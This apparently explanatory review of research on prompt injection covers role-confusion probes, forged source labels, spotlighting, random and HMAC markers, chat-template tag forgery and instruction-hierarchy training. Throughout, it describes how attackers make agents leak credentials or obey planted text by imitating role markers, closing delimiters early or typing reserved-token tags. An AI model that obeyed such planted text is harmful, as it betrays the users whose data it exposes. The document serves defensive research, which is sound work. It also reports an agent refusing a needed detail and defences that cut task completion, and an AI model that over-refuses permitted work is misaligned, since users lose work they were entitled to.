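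The researchers placed the same passage under all five roles, so only the markers differed. This matters because in real conversations, text with user markers also sounds like a user, so a classifier could score well by learning style. The researchers also added random filler to some sequences so that a token's position would not reveal its role.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They scored the conversation with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside user markers.

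| Text | Score for its original role, correct markers | No markers | Everything marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the markers barely changed the probes' scores, even though the probes had learned only the effect of markers. Wrong markers also had little effect, and the reasoning scored only 2% for Userness inside user markers. In this model, text that sounds like reasoning changes the hidden state much as the reasoning marker does.

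A larger test ran four models on user messages from 200 real conversations, with each whole conversation placed inside tool markers, as if it had come from a web page. Userness fell from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b, from 88.2% to 85.2% in gpt-oss-120b, from 88.1% to 78.7% in Nemotron-3-Nano and from 83.6% to 75.7% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It should have dropped to almost nothing if the markers determined the score. The score for tool output never passed 20%.

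### Role scores and attack success

If a model follows commands in a stranger's text because it registers that text as the user's, attacks with higher Userness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this with an agent that had command-line access and was asked to summarise a web page. Each page was a Wikipedia article containing a hidden command to upload a credentials file.

The same command appeared in 212 different frames. Some stated in plain words that the text was from the user. Others imitated the role markers of other companies' models, varied their formatting, or gave no hint of a role. The researchers measured Userness over the command's tokens only, so a frame could affect the score only by changing how the model represented the command.

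Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the top 5% by Userness. A written claim about origin moved the hidden states in the same direction as a genuine user marker.

Userness also predicted success among frames that declared the same role. In a logistic regression that controlled for the declared role, a 10-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (coefficient 6.01). At the same Userness, declaring the command to be the user's rather than the assistant's multiplied the odds by 2.3, so the probe did not capture the whole effect of the declaration.

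Ye and colleagues' other attack imitates the style of a model's own reasoning. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they removed the style and kept the argument.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tried role probes on two further models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B. They measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text, and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones.

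This supports a link between role scores and success, although the gap on Gemma is small. Gupta and Tembey caution that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. A measure of how much the model's attention had shifted from the user's task to the untrusted text did better than the role probes, at 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Role confusion may therefore be only part of the explanation, or a side effect of attention to the planted text.

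### What a linear probe can establish

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum can extract some information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined both extraction and use in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave models contradictory instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) and to answer in plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. But a probe on its last hidden state before the response had 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, in predicting which instruction it would follow.

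Part of that accuracy did not require access to the network, since a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which of them was in the system prompt reached 80%. The researchers then pushed Llama's hidden state, while it was writing, in the direction that the probes associated with following the system prompt. On a set of four conflicts, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only from 13% to 16%. The average of four other directions, each from a probe for one type of conflict, raised it to 53%, so the most accurate probe was a poor guide to what controlled the model's behaviour.

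Ye and colleagues' scores are accurate, and they also predict which attacks succeed. But the researchers changed Userness by changing the words around the command, and those words could affect the outcome in other ways. A stricter test would keep the words the same and change the hidden state directly, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did.

The probe's five probabilities must also add up to 100%, so it can't give a text a high score both for sounding like a user and for coming from a tool. A score of 88% for user and 9% for tool means that style outweighed the marker along the directions the probe had learned. The hidden state may still contain some information about the marker along other directions.

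Behavioural tests suggest that where text entered does affect what models do, including tests of models that Ye and colleagues probed. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions, with the operator's last. When the operator's instruction arrived in a genuine developer message, which gpt-oss models use for operator instructions, it won 88% of the conflicts in which one instruction won. The same words won 54% to 63% when they arrived in a user message with a written label attributing them to the operator. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b followed an instruction 20 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it and the other instruction were both in the user's message.

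These results can be reconciled with the probe results. In both behavioural tests, the competing instructions were alike in style, so style did little to counteract the markers. In the probe experiments, style and marker indicated different roles, and style had the larger effect. If this explanation is right, gpt-oss uses the markers, but an attacker can outweigh them by imitating the style of another role.

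Other models use the markers less, or in the wrong direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the system prompt added 45 points on their measure for Gemma 4 31B and subtracted 29 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Laddha and colleagues' tests of tool calls and file writing, all 14 models followed an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in a labelled user message. This drop did not occur in tasks without tools, so it may arise because the chat software also puts tool descriptions in the system message.

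Position is another cue, separate from style and markers. Ye and colleagues took conversations without markers, scrambled the order of the turns and inserted a genuine system prompt, with its markers, 100 tokens in. It scored about 5% as system text, while unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. Laddha and colleagues found that when one message contained two conflicting instructions, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. Position is harder to forge than style because the application usually decides where a retrieved page goes in the prompt, but the page's author still controls the order of the text within it.

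### Misreading the source or disregarding it

Ye and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because the model represents the stranger's text as the user's. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found evidence for a different explanation, that the model represents the source correctly but gives it too little weight. Zeng compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. Models showed stronger internal signs of detecting the system–user conflicts, but consistently resolved only the social ones.

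Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, kept an agent's task and evidence the same and changed only the authority of the evidence's source. The trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases when the evidence competed with the rest of the context, and in 1.7% when it supported the rest. The models responded to the source, but in most cases it didn't change their actions.

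Evidence that a model recognised a forgery and obeyed it anyway should be checked carefully. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported that models detected fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and carried out the instruction in 99.3%. The second version withdraws that interpretation. The rule used to identify detection had mostly matched negated phrases, and both judges agreed that the model had called the claim fabricated in none of the 150 repeated responses. The narrower conclusion is that probes can read surface cues to the source, and that models express doubt when prompted to.

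### Whether Gemini is a counterexample

Ye and colleagues conclude that, for models in general, sounding like a role is "indistinguishable" from being that role. Zhu's result shows that this does not hold for every model's behaviour, because Gemini disclosed the credential in 87% of attempts when the system text claimed authority and in none when a document did. That result does not contradict Ye and colleagues' measurements, which cover four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their evidence linking these measurements to attack success on agents comes from gpt-oss-20b alone.

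Gemini's result also doesn't prove that the model tracks where text entered. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an attack either by detecting where the text came from or by recognising a trick from its training. A model trained to reject official-looking notes next to passwords would also score 0% in Zhu's test. This would explain why "official" labels worked on the same model in some of Zhu's other experiments, since such training tends to cover some patterns and miss others. Position is another possible explanation, because system text normally comes before retrieved documents.

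A harmless version of the test could help decide between these explanations. The claim of authority could concern something innocent, such as the format of dates, so that nothing in the prompt resembles an attack. A model that tracks where text entered should still follow the claim in the system text but not in a document, while one that relies on learned suspicion should treat both cases the same.

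DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved more as the style hypothesis predicts, but Ye and colleagues did not probe either of Zhu's two models. DeepSeek may internally represent a document's label as system text, and quotation marks may prevent this, but so far only the disclosure rates are known.

### The stored reputations of news outlets

A source name can affect a model in another way, by calling up what the model learned about that source in training. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles under the names of eight outlets, and asked each model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. Their measure was the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its score for "No":

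credibility = z(Yes) − z(No)

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same articles an average score of +5.80 when they were attributed to Reuters and −4.59 when they were attributed to the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, these scores would correspond to a 99.7% and a 1% chance of "Yes". The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, though this figure is uncertain with so few outlets. The model also made errors, such as giving the *Daily Mail* a positive score when the website rates its credibility as low.

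An outlet's logo without its name produced a similar ranking, so the stored reputation is attached to images as well as words. To find where it affects the answer, Liao and Cao used activation patching. They ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the outlet, copied the last token's hidden state from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and measured how far the answer moved:

transfer = (score after copying − original score) / (donor's score − original score)

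A transfer of 0 means copying the layer's state changed nothing, and 1 means it carried over the whole difference. In a 28-layer network, the transfer was at most 0.05 up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, showed a similar jump about two thirds of the way through its layers. Because the patches changed only the last token, they show where the outlet's reputation reaches the answer, but the model may store the association itself elsewhere.

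A simple probe would have given a misleading location. A linear classifier separated reputable from disreputable outlets perfectly at every layer, including the first, because it could use their names. Classifiers trained on arbitrary labels for the same outlets also did well, averaging 64% accuracy. Liao and Cao therefore relied on patching, and on steering the hidden state along a direction associated with low credibility. The steering lowered the score of *New York Times* screenshots by 3.63 points.

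They also compared the outlet's influence with that of the article's evidence. Each story had two versions with the same facts, one well sourced and the other with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet had 1.79 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. Poorly sourced articles scored +1.58 under a reputable outlet's name, while well-sourced ones scored −1.00 under a disreputable outlet's name.

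Liao and Cao call this deference to the source over the evidence, but they asked the model about the source. A careful reader asked whether Reuters is a credible news source would also pay more attention to the name than to one article. When the prompt told the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the ratio fell from 1.79 to 0.05, so the model could evidently judge the sourcing when the task called for it.

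The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five of seven models, and the domain in a browser's address bar did so in four. A famous journalist's byline or a named expert in the text did so in none. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that institutions count for more than personal titles.

An address bar in a screenshot is part of the picture, unlike the application's own record of a page's address. Whoever makes the image can draw "reuters.com" in it as easily as the Reuters logo. The model may be right about Reuters' reputation, but it applies that reputation to any image in which the name appears.

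## Marking untrusted text inside the prompt

An application can change a page before the model receives it, even though it can't stop the page's author from writing "Source: Reuters". Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) named this technique spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The application alters untrusted text so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt. The system prompt describes the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. Spotlighting doesn't change the model, so developers can use it even if they can reach the model only through a vendor's interface.

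### Delimiting, datamarking and encoding

Spotlighting has three forms:

| Form | What the application does | How "Source: Reuters" reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the whole text | << Source: Reuters … >> |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a marker | Source:^Reuters |
| Encoding | Converts the text to another code, such as base64 | U291cmNlOiBSZXV0ZXJz |

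Delimiting is the easiest method to defeat. An attacker who knows the symbols can write the closing ">>" in the middle of the page, so that the text after it seems to be outside the document, where the model expects the developer's text. Hines and colleagues include delimiting only for comparison and advise against it.

Adding a closing symbol doesn't help an attacker get around datamarking, because the words after it are marked too. But if the application only replaces spaces with the marker, an instruction written without spaces stays unmarked, as does most Chinese or Japanese text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend inserting markers at random points between tokens. Datamarking also works poorly on program code, since spaces can be part of what the code means.

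Encoding makes the whole document look unlike ordinary prose, and a capable model can read the encoded text without a decoding tool. Its weakness depends on the code. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If an attacker writes "Fraq", the application turns it into "Send", and the model receives plain English instead of encoded text.

Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which they describe as a one-way transformation, although anyone can reverse it. Its advantage is that an attacker can't easily write text that turns into a readable command when encoded. Base64 output has no spaces, and the letters "Send", as a single base64 group, decode to three bytes that are not valid text in UTF-8, the encoding most web pages use.

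Hines and colleagues compared the three forms on 1,000 documents they wrote, each containing an instruction to reply with one keyword and nothing else. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

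Datamarking did not reduce the model's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well. The attacks were all variations on one simple command, so the results don't show how well marking works against an attacker who tries to evade it.

### What a mark shows about the Reuters line

In the interest-rate example, datamarking turns the start of the page into "Source:^Reuters^The^central^bank^has^raised^its^rate". The forged label carries the same mark as the rest of the page, which shows that it came from the search tool and not from the user or the developer.

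The mark doesn't show who wrote the page, because the application marks genuine Reuters reports and forgeries from the search tool in the same way. Since every genuine report and every forgery carries the mark, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't change the probability that Reuters wrote the page.

Marking is more useful against a page that impersonates the application. If the page contained "Application note: origin verified", the mark would show that the note came from the page and that the application had made no such check. The forged metadata in Zhu's experiments relied on this kind of confusion about a text's source.

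A false news item can mislead a model without that confusion. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting gives the model no signal when planted text resembles ordinary document content. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) traces the problem to current defences' assumption that an attack contains an instruction they can isolate or detect. A rule against obeying the page doesn't protect the model from a false statement such as "The bank has raised its rate", which contains no instruction.

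A single mark can also cover text by several people. An inbox search, for example, returns emails from different senders. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building prompt injection tests, divides such results into segments with one owner each. If an application puts one pair of delimiters around the whole result, the model can tell that all the emails came from outside, but not reliably where one ends and the next begins. A sender could then end their own email with a forged one that appears to come from someone else.

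### Fixed and random markers

A fixed delimiter is an in-band claim, because a page's author can write it as easily as "Source: Reuters". Some published tests of spotlighting use fixed delimiters. *RAISED* (2026) describes the version in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for agents, as putting « and » around every tool result. *AgentShield* (2026) tested this version on four models and found that it reduced attack success on Llama 3.3 but had no benefit or made things worse on the other three, raising attack success by 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. Such results are a poor guide to how well stronger forms of spotlighting work.

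To prevent forgery, the application can generate a new random marker each time it calls the model. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, there are N^k possibilities, and a single guess is right with probability 1/N^k. Twelve hexadecimal characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, give:

16^12 = 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 2.8 × 10^14

A page containing a million different guesses at the marker would have about a 1 in 280 million chance of including the right one. Whoever wrote the page can't copy the marker either, because the application generates it afterward. Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume that attackers have seen the entire system prompt, but a leaked marker does no harm if the application never reuses it.

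To rule out a chance match, the application can search the page for the marker before adding it, and generate another if it finds one. It can also use a reserved Unicode character that ordinary text doesn't contain, and delete any copies from incoming pages. With any of these precautions, the page's author can't write the real marker. The marker is then an out-of-band channel for information about the entry point, even though it reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the page.

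This protection depends on comparing characters exactly, which ordinary software does reliably but a language model may not. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that models can mistake delimiter-like characters in untrusted text for real structure. An attacker who guesses the wrong marker may therefore still mislead the model.

### Checking tags in the model's answer

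FATH, a defence by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, also uses secret markers in the model's output, where ordinary code can check them. For each query, the application generates five tags with HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute the result. The process has three steps:

1. The application puts the user's instruction inside one tag and the external text inside another.
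2. It tells the model to put its reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to any other instruction inside three separate tags.
3. Ordinary code looks for the tag reserved for the user's answer, passes on the text inside it and discards everything else.

The model can therefore respond to an injected command without harm, as long as it puts the response in the right place. If a page's author invents a tag, the code won't recognise it. But the model can see the real tags in its prompt, so the author can ask it to put the injected response where the user's answer belongs. The code can't detect this because it checks only the tag, not whether the text inside answers the user's question.

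Wang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which combined invented tags with a request to put the injected response in the authorised section. It never succeeded on GPT-3.5, but it succeeded 26% to 34% of the time on Llama 3 8B, depending on the injected task. Both models received secret tags, so the difference came from how the models handled the tags.

The researchers also tested the defence on GPT-3.5 with parts of it removed. The secrecy of the tags helped, but the instructions for sorting responses into tags mattered more. The attack succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the secret tags, and 34% to 56% of the time without the instructions.

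FATH also made ordinary answers somewhat worse. Average quality, as scored by GPT-3.5 on a ten-point scale, fell from 7.94 to 6.91 for GPT-3.5 and from 8.31 to 6.73 for Llama 3. Developers also have to write and adjust the prompts for each application.

### A genuine mark is not always an honoured one

Even if the application ensures that a mark is genuine, it can't ensure that the model will refuse instructions in the marked text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that no reversible marking can guarantee that refusal by itself. The proof is part of a wider framework for agent security, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified it.

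A marking is reversible if two different texts never produce the same marked text. Let mark(v) be the marked version of a text v, and mark⁻¹ the operation that recovers the original. Let react(v) be what some model does when it reads v without a mark, such as sending a password because v tells it to. Now imagine a second model that reacts to any marked text x in this way:

react′(x) = react(mark⁻¹(x))

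When the application gives this second model the marked page, x is mark(v), so:

react′(mark(v)) = react(mark⁻¹(mark(v))) = react(v)

The second model responds to the marked page exactly as the original model responded to the unmarked one, so an attack that worked without marking still works on the second model despite the marking.

Developers can't easily avoid this result by choosing a different marking. A model has to recover a page's content to summarise it, so a marking that preserves the content is normally reversible. A random marker doesn't help, because developers have to identify it to the model in the prompt.

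The proof concerns a worst-case model and doesn't show that any real model behaves this way. Dongol also proved that if a model never obeys marked text, that text can't cause any additional leak. Experiments have to test whether a given model meets that condition. The role probes described earlier give some reason to doubt that real models do, since in several models the style of a passage outweighed even genuine role markers.

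Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to the telephone network's in-band control tones, which callers could imitate. Random markers are more secure than those tones because an attacker can't produce them. But a language model is less reliable than telephone equipment, which responded to a tone in a fixed way, because the model may not respond to a marker at all.

### How much marking helps in practice

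Zhu compared five layouts of the same prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, again counting how often forged labels in a document led the model to disclose an invented credential.

| Prompt layout | Average disclosure under attack |
|---|---|
| Original layout | 20.67% |
| General warning added | 13.17% |
| Delimiters in the style of spotlighting | 4.00% |
| Separate sections for trusted instructions and untrusted data | 0.00% |
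| Explicit separation of system text and document text | 0.17% |

The explicit separation layout included an explanation that labels, policies and claims about origin inside a document were data and could not change the system's policy. Zhu calls this "channel separation", but both kinds of text still reached the model in one sequence of tokens. The layout worked because the model followed the explanation. The difference between 0.00% and 0.17% is too small to show which of the two layouts is better.

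The explanation worked less well on other models. In a test with retrieved documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro never disclosed the credential under the explicit separation, compared with 47% of the time under the strongest forged label without the separation. The same two rates were 20.5% and 98% for Qwen3.5-397B, 75.5% and 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 91.5% and 93.5% for GLM-4.7. Flash and GLM-4.7 disclosed the credential in at least 90% of attempts even when the document had no forged label, so confusion about the label's origin was not the main reason they disclosed it.

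A general warning can even increase disclosure. On Qwen3.5-397B, it raised the average from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests the warning may have drawn the model's attention to the credential.

These percentages also depend on whether the attack is static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning changed in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that static attacks on spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time.

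Random markers don't remove the problem. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran a public competition (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025) in which 839 people tried to take over a simulated email assistant by sending it messages. The spotlighting version of the assistant used both delimiters with a random ending and datamarking with a random string. Participants knew how the defence worked, but not the exact delimiters.

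In one scenario, a user asked about a budget, and the assistant searched a mailbox for the ten most relevant emails. To win, an attacking team had to get its email into those results and make the assistant send a confidential profit forecast to an outside address. Of the teams that attempted this against GPT-4o-mini with spotlighting, 52.9% eventually succeeded. Teams could try as often as they liked, so this figure can't be compared with a success rate per attempt. Adding three attack detectors to spotlighting reduced the share of successful teams to 16.6%.

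Some winning messages in the competition looked like ordinary office email. In one, a supposed colleague called Nate asked the recipient to send an overdue confirmation, said the boss was angry, and offered pizza and beer in thanks.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the assistant no longer works properly. With spotlighting and long inputs, almost no attacks succeeded on Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 could not process the complicated formatting.

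Developers may be able to find markers that models respond to more reliably. *LTBD* (2026) describes delimiters that are trained rather than chosen by a developer, while the model stays unchanged. These delimiters still work only to the extent that the model responds to them.

### Instructions that the user needs

A model that refused every instruction in marked text would be safer but less useful. Mavali, Pape and colleagues built a test from 89 command-line tasks in *No More, No Less* (2026). They removed a necessary detail from the user's request in each task and put it somewhere the agent would normally look, such as a file, next to an unrelated instruction. The agent had to use the detail and ignore the unrelated instruction.

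The researchers tried six defences on three agents. Some used another model to clean the text before the agent read it, which often also removed useful detail. On GPT-5.4 mini, one such defence reduced the rate of carrying out the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%, but also reduced task completion from 36% to 1%. Spotlighting and a similar prompt-based method let the agents finish more tasks, but stopped fewer unrelated actions.

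Without any added defence, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the unrelated instructions it saw. In one task, it had to recover data from a damaged database. A note beside the database explained the damage and also asked for the computer's system version to be saved to a file. Claude used the explanation but rejected the request as "not from the user". The explanation hadn't come from the user either, so both would have carried the same mark of origin. The explanation differed from the request because it helped with the user's task.

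## Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Message roles come with the model, whereas each application has to invent its own delimiters and datamarks and explain them to the model. Chat software labels every message with a role, for example system, user or tool, using tokens that ordinary text should not be able to produce. The developer trains the model to give instructions from some roles priority over instructions from others.

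### How a chat becomes tokens

Most tokens in a model's dictionary stand for pieces of text. A few reserved tokens stand for no text at all, and chat software uses them to show where messages begin and end. In Llama 3, the ordinary tokens have numbers from 0 to 127,999, and the reserved ones have numbers from 128,000 up. If a user asks Llama 3 "Has the bank raised its rate?", the model receives this message:

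| Part of the message | What the model receives | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the role name | Reserved token 128,006 | Chat software |
| "user" | An ordinary token | Chat software |
| End of the role name | Reserved token 128,007, then a blank line | Chat software |
| "Has the bank raised its rate?" | Ordinary tokens | The user |
| End of the message | Reserved token 128,009 | Chat software |

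The word "user" is an ordinary token here, and it names a role only because it stands between two reserved tokens. A search result has the same structure with a different role name, and the page with the "Source: Reuters" line appears where the user's question would be.

Chat templates write each reserved token as a tag, a short string of ordinary characters. The tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, converts the tag into the reserved token. A page's author can type the same characters, and the result depends on the software:

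- Some software joins all the messages into one string and converts tags wherever it finds them. The tags in the page then become real reserved tokens. The author can end the tool message early and open a new one with the system role, and the model receives the same tokens as if the developer had written it. This is the same flaw as the apostrophe in "Fred's Pizza".
- Other software turns off tag conversion for the text of each message. A tag in the page then becomes several ordinary tokens, for brackets and pieces of words, and nothing the author types can produce token 128,006.

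Hugging Face's tokenisers convert tags in any text into special tokens unless the developer changes a setting. OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when it finds a tag. Companies that host their own models do this conversion on their servers, but a developer who runs an open-weight model has to check how the tokeniser handles tags.

When the software handles tags correctly, role markers are an out-of-band channel. Like a parameterised query, they prevent input from changing the structure of the token sequence, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow that structure. The model can still read a tag spelled out in ordinary text, and the evidence on role confusion shows that wording can influence it more than genuine markers do.

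### What a role guarantees

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, each message has a role field that "specifies the source". The application sets this field, and the model cannot set it. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from end users. The model produces assistant messages, and programs such as a search tool produce tool messages.

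The role therefore shows how the application classified a text, not necessarily who wrote it. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. It also describes the user role as a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. If a program fetches the interest-rate page and pastes it into a user message, the page gets the user role even though its author forged nothing. The system role is better protected because only OpenAI can add system messages.

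### Early training methods

A reserved token affects whose instructions a model follows only after the model is trained to use it that way. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. They used two kinds of example. In the first, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to satisfy all of them. In the second, a lower-ranked message contradicted a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked message. They treated any instruction found in a web page as the second kind.

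StruQ and SecAlign, two academic defences published in 2025, apply the idea to a simpler case with one trusted instruction and one block of untrusted data. StruQ separates the two with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data. In some of its training examples, the data contains a stray instruction, and the target response answers the original instruction.

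SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer. For a prompt x that contains an injected instruction, y⁺ is a response to the user's instruction and y⁻ is a response to the injected one. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly differences between the two models affect the loss, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the model makes y⁺ more likely than the frozen copy does, and y⁻ less likely. StruQ's training rewards only y⁺, without directly penalising y⁻.

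### IH-Challenge

OpenAI traces several kinds of failure, including leaks of private information and successful prompt injections, to the same cause, which is that the model follows the wrong instruction. In March 2026, the company released a set of training tasks aimed at that cause. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as system, developer, user, tool, from highest to lowest, and describe it with sets of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of the role in place i. Then:

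Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the developer requires an answer in JSON and the user asks for French. The model can do both by writing JSON with French text. If a web page also contains an instruction to answer in plain prose, no response can follow all three instructions, and the model should ignore the one from the page.

This rule gives tool results a little authority, but a safe assistant should give them none unless the user asks for it. If the page instead contains a request to recommend a certain website, the rule implies that the model should comply, because a JSON answer in French could include the recommendation. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore such a request.

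Guo and colleagues wanted the tasks to be easy apart from the conflict, so that a failure would show that the model had followed the wrong message. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. A system message might ban the word "pixel", for example, and the program only has to search the response for that word. There are four families of task:

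- Some have a single rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or always writing valid JSON.
- Others combine two to six of these rules.
- A third group requires the model to extract something from a message and report it in a strict format, such as the latest city name on a single line.
- The last group contains harmless requests that another model has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure.

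During training, an attacking model with no safety training writes the message that fills the slot. It drafts a message, checks whether the current version of the defending model's response passes the grader, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The defending model then answers the final message several times, and the grader's verdicts are the reward. The attacks get harder as the defending model improves.

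Guo and colleagues chose programs as graders because a model judge can make mistakes that training would reinforce. In one example, the system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case, and a developer message asked for a capital letter. The defending model correctly answered "positive", but the judge ruled that the attacker had won.

They trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original:

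| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| User contradicts system | 84% | 95% |
| User contradicts developer | 83% | 95% |
| Developer contradicts system | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |

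One held-out test of forged provenance puts a fake system message inside a lower-ranked message to claim the system's authority. The trained model resisted this attack substantially better than the original model did, although its training had not included such attacks. Training can therefore teach a model to discount some false claims about rank that were not in its training.

The rise from 44% to 100% is less conclusive than it looks, because the internal test uses a fixed set of attacks. The gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only 3 points. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. For each combination of model and task type, there was a bounty to share, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained model, with an average of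 52. This rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the responses. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, and it succeeded more often as its training went on.

When the harmless requests were left out of the training, the model scored slightly higher on robustness, at 95.7%, but its score for handling permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with them, the training lowered the model's win rate in ordinary conversation against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

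### Instructions in tool results

The companies' published rules are stricter about tool results than the IH-Challenge formula. In its October 2025 spec, OpenAI gives "no authority" to tool messages, quoted text, file attachments and images. The model should treat any instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

That permission can be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI tells the model to consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user is likely to know about that text. The model should trust an instruction file in the current project more than a text file in a downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all. If the user might want an instruction followed but it could cause serious harm, the model should ask the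 user first.

Pasted text is harder to handle because it arrives with the user's role. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article tells the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward what it finds. The model should write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. The role doesn't show where the article ends, so the model has to guess. The spec advises developers to avoid this problem by putting untrusted text in a separate type of content block where one is available, or otherwise in a structured format such as JSON.

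Anthropic's rules for Claude, set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lead to much the same result. They distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everything else in the conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build applications, and the users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that they are there, but act on what the user wants. When one copy of Claude gives work to another, it should also treat the reply as a conversational input.

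### Messages that claim a higher rank

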